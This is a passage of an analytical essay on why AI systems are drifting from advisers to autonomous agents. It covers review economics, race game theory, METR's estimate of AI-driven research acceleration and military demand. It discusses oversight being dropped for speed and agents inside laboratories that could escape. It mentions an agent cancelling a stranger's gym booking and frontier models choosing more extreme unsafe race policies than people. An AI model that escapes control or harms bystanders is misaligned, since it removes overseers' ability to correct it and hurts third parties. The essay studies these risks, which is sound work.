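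Another result comes closer to separating the two contributions. Dubach recounts in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* that in February 2026 GPT-5.2 derived a new formula about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. The formula describes a quantity that physicists had long assumed to be zero. According to OpenAI, the physicists first worked out the simplest cases by hand, and GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and guessed the general formula. A version of GPT-5.2 inside a scaffold then spent about 12 hours deriving and proving the same formula. Here a good answer was enough to discover the formula, though the proof came from the long run.

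More proofs have followed. *First ASI indicators achieved* (lifearchitect, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal reasoning model resolved the planar unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, in May. By late November, AI had also proved the Riemann hypothesis and found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication (Aaronson, 2026, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). A mathematician needs a written proof from such a system. The system may need thousands of steps to find it, but those steps require computers and a proof checker, not access to e-mail.

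The factoring records of September 2026 needed more access. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition broke the public factoring record, which had stood since 2020, with an 862-bit number. *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall) reported the next day that Lu had seemingly used no AI, but *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) credits graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents with helping. Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number, 16 days after Lu's record by Ivezic's count in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both prime factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them.

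Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, and the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). That is an average of about 1,100 GPUs. Claude also managed the work as a low-priority job on up to 2,048 GPUs, filling the gaps between other jobs (technews, 2026, *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*). The underlying algorithm did not get meaningfully faster. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that monitors such attacks, describes the year's records as faster engineering.

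Moving software to new hardware suits an agent well because it requires compiling the code, running it, reading the errors and trying again, often hundreds of times. A model that only answered questions could have written the same code, but a person would have had to give it every error message.

In November, Google DeepMind's agents went beyond engineering and found two cheaper ways to attack old 1,024-bit RSA keys, one for forging signatures and one for factoring. The agents worked with human cryptographers, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, and the people who guided them deserve part of the credit.

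### Automated laboratories

In 2023, a team in Berkeley reported that its A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making inorganic powders, had produced 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Models trained on published recipes proposed the first attempts, which produced 35 of the 41. The laboratory made the other six by changing recipes that had failed. Most of the reported successes therefore came from good initial answers, with robots doing the mixing and heating.

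Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data behind A-Lab's reported successes and concluded that it had made no new materials. In their view, the automated analysis had often misidentified known, disordered compounds as the new, ordered target compounds. An autonomous laboratory can repeat an error like this for weeks because its analysis records each wrong result as a success.

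In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported the results of connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to make a protein cheaply without living cells. GPT-5 designed mixtures, the laboratory tested them, and the results went back to the model. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost was 40% below the previous best. Testing at this scale required robots. But with only six rounds, a biologist could have reviewed each batch of about 6,000 mixtures before it ran, at least in outline, so the model hardly needed to act without permission.

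### The same model with and without help

Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more informative than famous successes. The scores below are from 2024 and 2025, and current models do much better, but each row keeps the model the same and changes only its setup.

| Test | Model | Without help | With help | Type of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, a school mathematics contest | OpenAI's o4-mini | 92.7% | 99.5% | Running Python code |
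| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions | xAI's Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | Code and web search |
| SWE-bench Lite, a set of software faults | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 56% | 250 attempts instead of one |
| CodeContests, a set of programming problems | Gemma 2B | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 attempts instead of one |

Running code removed more than 90% of o4-mini's errors. Contest problems have short numerical answers that a program can often find by trying every case, so the gain would probably be smaller on a problem that needs a new idea. Web search may also have let Grok 4 look up some answers instead of working them out.

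The results in the last two rows require hardly any extra autonomy. A fixed program can ask the same question 250 times without letting the model decide anything about the next attempt, though in the software test each attempt used a scaffold to find and edit files. But the figures count a problem as solved if any attempt passes the tests. Without a reliable test, someone has to pick the right answer out of 250, and methods such as majority voting stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

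Some of the apparent benefit of agency may therefore come from making many attempts and having a good checker. This matters especially in mathematics, where Lean can reject bad proofs with very little computation. A fair test of PSI's system would run the same model in many independent attempts, using the same total computation, and see whether any of them proved the conjecture.

### Which work gains from autonomy

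Autonomy helps most when a task has many steps, each step depends on the last result, and a test that is easy to run shows whether things are improving. Proving a theorem in Lean, adapting software and repairing faults all fit this description. So does controlling a plasma, which also requires speed. The access a system needs varies widely by task. A system that proves theorems can work on an isolated machine, while one that runs a factoring job needs control of a large computer cluster.

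A system that only answers questions is enough when the goal is a single prediction, such as a protein's shape, or when experiments are slow. If a cell culture takes two weeks to grow, an agent gains little by choosing the next experiment in a second instead of waiting until Monday for a biologist to approve it.

Research without a clear measure of progress falls in between. In *quadratic sieve*, Lawrence used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to study a method of factoring. Codex could do every step of the calculation, but he couldn't get it to do the full analysis with any autonomy. It had trouble dividing its effort among writing code, collecting measurements and working out the theory. Later models may well manage this, but it is a different challenge from solving a hard problem that someone has already stated.

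People also rely heavily on good answers to understand a result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs by the next day, although Lean had certified some. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one of the paper's central constructions was supposed to achieve, and it pieced together an answer from claims scattered through the text.

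## Why users pay for systems that do the work themselves

People often want an AI to do something for them, though sometimes they want only an explanation. Gwern points out that traders want profit, not excellent advice on which stock to hold for a few microseconds. Similarly, drivers want to reach their destination, and good directions are a substitute for a car that drives itself. Gwern therefore expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. This argument would hold even if oracles were just as intelligent as agents, because it depends on what people want and on how much waiting for a human slows a fast machine.

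### The arithmetic of waiting

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a job can gain when only part of it gets faster. Suppose human review takes up a share h of the time, and the rest of the work becomes s times faster. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so the speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a ten-hour job includes two hours of review, h = 0.2. An AI that does the other eight hours ten times faster cuts the job to 2 hours 48 minutes, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even if the AI worked instantly, the two hours of review would remain, so the job could be at most five times faster.

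| Speed of the other work | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 hours | 8 hours | 1.25 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 2 hours 48 minutes | 48 minutes | 3.5 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 2 hours 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 26 times faster |

The reviewer takes the same time in the last row as in the first, but users are much more tempted to do without one. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so better software can never make the system more than twice as fast. That is a severe handicap against fully automatic rivals.

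As AI gets cheaper, human checking can take up a larger share of the cost of AI work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. Suppose a company pays $100 for some AI work and $20 for a person to check it. If the cost of the AI work fell fourfold each year, it would be about $1.56 after three years, and checking would be 93% of the bill. The paper also notes that tasks which still need people would become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. If the company spent its savings on larger models or harder tasks, however, checking would remain a smaller share.

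Amdahl's law describes one job at a time, but a reviewer can start other jobs while an agent works. In the ten-hour example, a reviewer who always has finished work to review can complete a job every two hours. Once the reviewer is that busy, adding more agents only lengthens the queue of work waiting for review.

Agents at Anthropic spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

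If people never kept agents waiting, these sessions would be a fifth as long. But an agent can wait all night while someone sleeps, so the figure overstates the time people spend checking. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, adds that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and it may not.

### When checking pays for itself

Suppose a review costs $20, and 2% of an AI's results contain an error that the reviewer would catch. On average, the company spends

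$20 / 0.02 = $1,000

on reviews for each error it catches. Dropping the review saves money only if an error costs less than $1,000. A clumsy sentence in an internal memo costs less than that, and a wrong drug dose usually costs far more.

Real reviewers miss things and sometimes make correct work worse. Let p be the probability of an error, d the share of errors the reviewer catches, and L the cost of an error. Let f be the probability that the reviewer spoils a correct result, M the cost when that happens, and c the cost of the review. Reviewing pays if

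p × d × L > c + f × M.

If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the break-even point in the example rises from $1,000 to $2,000. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of its results are wrong, and the reviewer again catches every error, the break-even point rises to $10,000. Better AI therefore makes it profitable to drop review from increasingly expensive work.

Chess shows what happens when f × M becomes important. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had lost to the computer Deep Blue the year before, introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer. At first, according to Gwern, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later the human players mostly picked among moves the computer suggested, which still improved play a lot. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament whose entrants included grandmasters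 with computers of their own. But from about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes that the opposing computer could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. The human contribution has since shrunk mainly to preparing openings. By then, having a human review moves during the game did more harm than good, even if the review was free.

It was easy to find out that human help no longer improves a chess program's play, because programs can play thousands of games and every game has a clear result. Gwern suggests that airline pilots may be in a similar position to human chess players, since human error now causes most accidents. The evidence about pilots is weaker, because accident statistics leave out the flights that pilots saved.

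Most software has always run without a person reviewing its output. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky argued that people overestimate how often programs offer suggestions, because those are the programs they notice. He thought human advice usually costs too much or adds too little, and that programmers ask for it mainly where software can't yet do something that people can.

These examples support automation when errors are rare or do little harm. A car's fuel system can do only a few things, and engineers tested them before the car left the factory. An agent with a web browser and a credit card can make mistakes that nobody has tested for.

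High-frequency trading, another of Yudkowsky's examples, shows how expensive a rare error can be. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended trades to the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business can stay profitable with many people in the loop. An estimate of L from the firm's ordinary bad trades would have been far too low. An automatic limit on how much the system could buy or sell would have prevented most of the loss without requiring a person to approve every order.

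Buyers also tend to consider only the harms that fall on them. The man whose agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation moved up the waiting list, while the stranger lost a place. Reviewing an agent's actions may therefore not be worthwhile for the buyer, even when it would be for everyone affected taken together.

### What customers delegate and what they pay for

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of Claude through its programming interface, which lets other companies' software call the model, was automation. On the chat website, the share was about 50%. The chat share has not risen much since then. Collaborative use made up 52% of chats in November 2025 and 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

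Anthropic's category of automation covers any task that a user hands over with little further input. "Translate this document" counts, although the model only returns text. The figures therefore measure how much people delegate, and an oracle could do much of that work.

In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic compared Claude Code, its agent for programmers, with its chat and office products. A blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products and one human prompt in Claude Code. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on a five-point scale of how much the user left to the model. About two thirds of this gap arose because users left more to the model on the same kinds of task, and a gap remained when the products ran the same model. Some of the gap probably arose because people who want to delegate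 have a reason to choose an agent.

The report also shows that people often want the answer itself. Explanations were the most common product of chat and office conversations, at 17%, and guidance made up another 11%. In personal conversations, explanations and recommendations together accounted for almost half. Someone who asks what a diagnosis means wants to understand it, and once they do, there is no further task for an agent.

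Coding agents have sold very well. Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at over $500 million in September 2025, $1 billion that November and $2.5 billion in February 2026. Customers clearly value a system that edits files and runs tests. Revenue is an imperfect measure of that value, though, because customers pay for tokens and an agent uses many more of them than a chatbot.

Other businesses were slower to adopt agents. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 23% said they were expanding the use of an agent anywhere. That figure did not exceed 10% in any single function. The survey is old for this field, and models have become much better at long tasks since.

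### What more code is worth

If agents remove a bottleneck, output should rise. At Anthropic, code changes per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and August 2026. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters added much more code afterwards. Coworkers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. But the engineers had not adopted agents at random, and those who expected to benefit most may have adopted them first.

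Output rose outside engineering too. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through the company, it closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts.

Still, writing code is only one part of making a software product, so a large increase in code can bring a much smaller increase in finished products. For example, AI might make a firm's coding 2.8 times faster but its whole release process only 1.3 times faster.

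If h is now the share of the original work that AI did not speed up, Amdahl's law gives

h + (1 − h)/2.8 = 1/1.3,

so h ≈ 0.64. At this firm, nearly two thirds of the original work of producing a release lay outside coding, in tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and finding out whether users like it. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times faster.

Such a firm would gain much less from coding agents than one would expect from the amount of code, and it would have a reason to hand agents the remaining steps. Some of those steps are conversations between people. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and that the increase is 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody. Part of the overall rise comes from the company's growth.

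### Services with a defined end

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected customers to get what they want without buying the kind of agents people fear. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with a limited budget and time. One service might propose shapes for a bridge, a second calculate the loads and a third estimate the cost, while engineers choose among the results. Some services would develop new ones. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could do, including automating AI research, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

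Drexler's case is partly economic. A customer ordering a bridge design wants it by a known date and at a known price. A machine with open-ended goals offers that customer nothing extra and is harder to test. Specialised systems should also be cheaper to run than one system that knows everything. If he is right, demand for outcomes does not create demand for agents with lasting goals.

The products on sale partly match Drexler's picture of AI as bounded services. A coding agent usually receives one task, works on it, reports and stops, which makes it a genie in Bostrom's terms. The main difference is that one general model now performs most of the services. Agents that run indefinitely fit the picture less well because they have no natural end point. Drexler's argument is also not a defence of oracles, since a bounded service may still send an email or pay an invoice.

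In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues rejected the goal of autonomy altogether. They considered it unproductive as well as dangerous, because it treats intelligence as something a machine has alone, when people mostly get things done together. They wanted developers to build systems that help people cooperate. AI has since proved theorems in long autonomous runs, which is evidence against calling autonomy unproductive in general, but the extra meetings at Anthropic fit their view that much of the work is social.

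### How fast organisations can change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the social part of the work to determine how quickly AI brings gains. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, once owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

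Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, after a year and a half of rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and call AI transformative, but still think people and organisations will change more slowly. For example, an AI might propose a hundred promising drugs in a week, but each would still need years of clinical trials. A company that replaced its drug-discovery oracle with an agent would gain very little, because the delay comes from the trials.

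They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out research projects, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In the review formula, p is high for such work, and a wrong conclusion can mislead everyone who builds on it.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Their accounts fit the comparison with electricity, because the most valuable uses often required a company to reorganise jobs around the AI. Where companies had not done so, agents sometimes shifted work onto other people. Some heavy users sent colleagues seven-page AI-written instructions, which took seconds to produce and much longer to understand. Employees called these "Claude grenades". One large law firm considered having staff build a recruitment dashboard with AI,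 but dropped the idea after working out what the software would cost to own.

People may still come to prefer agents to oracles, even if the change is slow. Factories were slow to electrify, but they eventually did. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and its sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix only in 2020, but passengers now pay for them, as one would expect from Gwern's argument. Kapoor and colleagues themselves regard resistance to self-driving cars as an obstacle to progress, because they consider the cars safer than human drivers.

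### Who answers for a mistake

In medicine and law, a professional is usually responsible for the result, so much of the AI in those fields only gives advice. Suppose an error would cost $1 million in harm and compensation, and a doctor's review costs $20. The review pays for itself if it prevents at least one error in 50,000 cases, so a hospital would save money by dropping it only if the AI were extremely reliable.

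Hospitals have had reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tool from the medical-software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospital use it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Because the tool only gave warnings, doctors could still find the patients it missed. But they also had to spend time on each false alarm, which is a drawback of keeping a system advisory.

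Lawyers are personally responsible for the filings they sign, even if AI wrote the first draft. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Some places also forbid AI to give legal advice. Kapoor and colleagues see these bans, too, as protecting existing arrangements at the expense of progress, so the quality of legal AI is not the only reason it is kept in an advisory role.

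Liability can also move to the company that makes the system. In 2018 American regulators authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the images. Its maker accepted responsibility for its performance. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Both tasks are narrow, and IDx-DR still leaves treatment to a doctor. But they show that a profession can remain cautious overall while handing its most routine decisions to AI.

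### From approving steps to checking results

The heaviest users have quickly increased the amount of work they delegate. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a 2025 study of the company's staff, found that most employees thought they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. Over the preceding six months, human messages per coding task had fallen from 6.2 to 4.1, and the typical run of actions without human input had grown from about 10 to 21. By the following summer, agents were working more hours than people. Anthropic sells these agents and presses its staff to use them, so other companies may follow slowly or not at all.

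However, Anthropic's March 2026 report on Claude users found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to work through it with the model. Their conversations were also about four percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for task, model and country. The June report found that users took about one and a half times as many turns on work typical of the best-paid third of occupations as on work typical of the worst-paid third. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios in January that Claude does worst on the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable there. As agents take over the easier work, people seem to turn to problems that agents still get wrong.

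At Anthropic, the share of interactive sessions that employees devoted to building and monitoring their agents' work rose from 10% to 22%. People need skill to recognise a bad result, and they usually gained it by doing the work themselves. Some of the law firms in Anthropic's interviews now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together so that the juniors still develop judgement. In Anthropic's own technical departments, however, junior staff fell from 27% of new hires to 9%. If other companies do the same, good reviewers may become scarcer and c may rise, which would make review harder to justify even where it still catches errors.

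In software, engineers have already moved from approving each step to checking the finished result. An engineer may still read every change before it reaches customers, but by then the agent has run hundreds of commands that nobody approved. This is reasonable when the agent works on a copy of the code that the engineer can throw away, but reviewing the changes afterward offers no protection if one of those commands deletes a customer's data.

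## Whether competition forces developers to build agents

Many customers want work done rather than advice about it, so agents are profitable. But companies sometimes turn down profitable business. In 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes, giving up about $2 billion a year in sales, and it stayed in business. The race argument makes a stronger claim about AI, that a developer who would rather sell only advice must build agents anyway. This is true only if all of the following hold:

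- Agents give their developer a large advantage, in revenue or in the speed of its research.
- At least one capable rival is willing to take that advantage.
- A developer that abstains loses something it can't do without, such as the money to train its next model.
- No binding agreement stops the rivals from building agents.

CVS could stop selling cigarettes because no other chain could use cigarette profits to make CVS's pharmacies obsolete. An AI developer that gives up agents has more reason to worry, since a rival might spend its revenue from agents on better models and use the agents to help build them.

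### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between selling only advice and building agents. The table gives the payoff to the developer making the choice.

| | The other stays advisory | The other builds agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stay advisory | 3 | 1 |
| Build agents | 4 | 2 |

Each developer gets 1 more by building agents, whatever the other does. So both build them and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept to advisory systems. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Bengio told Wiblin that companies and countries face the same kind of dilemma when they cut corners on safety to stay competitive.

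The result depends on the numbers. Suppose the only developer with agents gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers don't trust them yet. Each developer then does best by copying the other. If t is the probability that the other stays advisory, abstaining is better when

3t + (1 − t) > 2.5t + 2(1 − t),

which means t > 2/3. A developer who thinks there is a 60% chance of restraint will build agents, even though both would be better off if neither did.

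Subtracting 1.5 from the original payoffs for building agents, to represent a burden such as a fine or an insurance premium, makes abstaining better whatever the rival does. Any deduction above 1 has this effect. With a deduction of 1.5, a developer whose rival abstains gets 2.5 by building agents and 3 by abstaining, and one whose rival builds them gets 0.5 by building and 1 by abstaining. The deduction could also represent the developer's own strong dislike of building agents, so the race argument applies only to developers whose reluctance is fairly mild.

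Whether developers build agents depends partly on who bears the harm. Suppose each developer that builds agents causes expected harm worth 1.6, split equally between the two developers. A lone builder gets 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, which is more than the 3 each gets if both abstain. If both build, each gets 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is more than the 0.2 a developer gets by abstaining alone. Both therefore build agents and get 0.4 each instead of 3. If the law made each builder pay for all the harm it caused, building would cost 1.6 and both would abstain.

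Developers that compete year after year have another reason for restraint. Suppose that in the original game each developer builds only advisory systems until the other builds agents, after which both build agents every year. A developer that breaks this truce gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. If the race continues from one year to the next with probability δ, the expected loss is δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain when δ is one half or more. The truce is harder to keep if one developer could soon win outright, as Karnofsky expected in 2011. Each developer must also be able to see what the other is building.

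### Models of the race

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a more general model, *Racing to the Precipice*, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each developer chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so the developer with the highest value of capability minus s wins. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much developers mind a rival winning. In a disaster everyone gets 0.

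Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can win by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore keep its lead only if

s ≤ Δ/e.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e, which measures how much developers hate losing, is 1, the leader's safety can't exceed 0.2, so the chance of disaster is at least 80%. With e = 0.4 the limit rises to 0.5, and with e = 0.2 the leader can be completely safe. Requiring a person to approve each step is a safety measure that slows development, so the model fits the choice between advisers and agents fairly well. In this model, developers have to be reckless only when the race is close and they hate losing.

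The models differ on who suffers when something goes wrong. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly, but an unsafe developer bears the risk itself. If that risk is large enough, it has the same effect as the cost above 1 in the two-developer game. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes instead that a catastrophe at one company destroys what every company has at stake.

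*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power among serving customers, safety and research on more capable AI. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months. In the more pessimistic version of the model, the probability of a catastrophe is 75% with racing and 4.1% with the common rule. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than under the common rule.

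In Gan's model, companies choose how fast to go, not whether to build agents, though waiting for human approval also slows them down. A more serious limitation is that Gan assumes the companies race at this speed and calculates how strong competition would have to be to explain it, rather than measuring competition directly. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would explain forgoing only 0.0075 of that reduction, so Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership.

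The same model includes a case where competition doesn't cause a race. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. But real companies publish late and keep their best methods secret.

People may also race when the payoffs don't require it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's unsafe choices depended more on the state of the competition than on the level of risk or their attitude to risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company game in which the unsafe choice always pays more in the current round but raises the risk of a setback for whoever wins. Frontier language models followed more extreme policies in this game than people did. Laboratory games are weak evidence about a company with thousands of employees,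 but these results suggest that executives could feel forced to build agents simply because they are behind.

### Selection among developers

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks makes a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that doesn't depend on developers calculating payoffs. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI systems vary, developers copy features of the successful ones, and companies that leave more decisions to AI may outcompete companies that leave fewer. Hendrycks expects this process to favour systems that act with little human oversight, even if nobody set out to build them.

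For example, suppose advisory AI companies have 90% of the industry's revenue and grow by 20% a year, while companies that sell agents have 10% and grow by 80%. The ratio of agent revenue to advisory revenue then increases by half each year. After ten years, agents bring in more than 86% of the revenue, although no company has changed what it sells.

The advisory companies in this example have also grown sixfold. Selection can make agents dominant without forcing a particular developer to build them. Not building agents puts a developer out of business only if it must keep up with the leaders to survive, which may be the case at the frontier. According to Genewein and colleagues, investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the last decade. If the cost of training a leading model rose at the same rate, it would be about 16 times as high after three years,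 while the revenue of a company growing by 20% a year would be only 1.7 times its original level.

Selection can also work against autonomy. Customers drop an agent that deletes their data, and a court can take away a company's profits if its agents cause harm. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on what customers and governments reward, which people can change.

### The developers' reasons

Developers' statements suggest that they chose to build agents for several reasons besides competition. OpenAI stated its aim of building "highly autonomous systems" in its 2018 charter, when nobody was selling general-purpose AI agents and ChatGPT was more than four years away. Bengio and colleagues trace the aim back further, writing that AI researchers have pursued intelligence and agency together for decades because they took human thinking as their model.

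Anthropic's reasoning is closer to the race argument. The company has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. A developer would make the same call if it preferred joint restraint but didn't want to hold back alone, or if it wanted credit for caution without giving anything up, so the call doesn't show which is true of Anthropic.

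Bengio gave Wiblin another explanation, based on conversations with people inside the leading companies. He said the companies are so focused on short-term competition that they put all their attention into small changes to the current method. He thinks they have the money to try a different method but lack the attention. If he is right, competition is keeping companies on their present path, but partly through habits they could afford to change.

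None of these reasons shows that a frontier company must sell agents. Whether it must depends on how much it would lose by selling only advice.

### Agents that help build their successors

The strongest evidence of a large advantage comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, up to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

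On the main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

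METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. On the simplest reading, Anthropic now progresses at about 2 times its old rate, and would progress at about 1.2 times that rate without AI. A rival that refused all help from AI would then fall behind by an extra 0.8 years of old-pace progress each year.

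An advisory developer would give up less than this, because its researchers could still ask an oracle for code and ideas and run the experiments themselves. METR's estimate covers all help from AI and does not separate out the agents' share. Much of that help probably comes from agents, given how much of the company's work they now do. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

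Competition also affects how much outsiders can learn about developers' progress. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it with the stated aim of protecting information that could accelerate other developers. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, as Brinsa also recounts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Rivals will find a truce hard to keep if they can't see how far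 each company has got.

A developer could also use agents in its own laboratory and sell only an oracle. It would keep most of the research advantage and lose only the revenue from selling agents. Customers would be safer, but the agents inside the company could still escape or cause damage.

### Military demand

Armies have a reason to prefer agents because agents can act faster. If two armies have equally intelligent systems, but one system aims and fires while the other tells a soldier where to aim, the second army will lose many exchanges by a few seconds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

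The United States and China have no agreement that would remove this pressure, and President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On 29 September, the White House and six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Gan expects the accord to have no effect on the race, because it doesn't limit speed and each company still gains as much by going faster.

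In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said that it had kept similar limits, so it's unclear whether it accepted terms that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic lost an important customer but still makes one of the two strongest public models, which suggests that a developer can survive such a refusal.

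### The attack on Hugging Face

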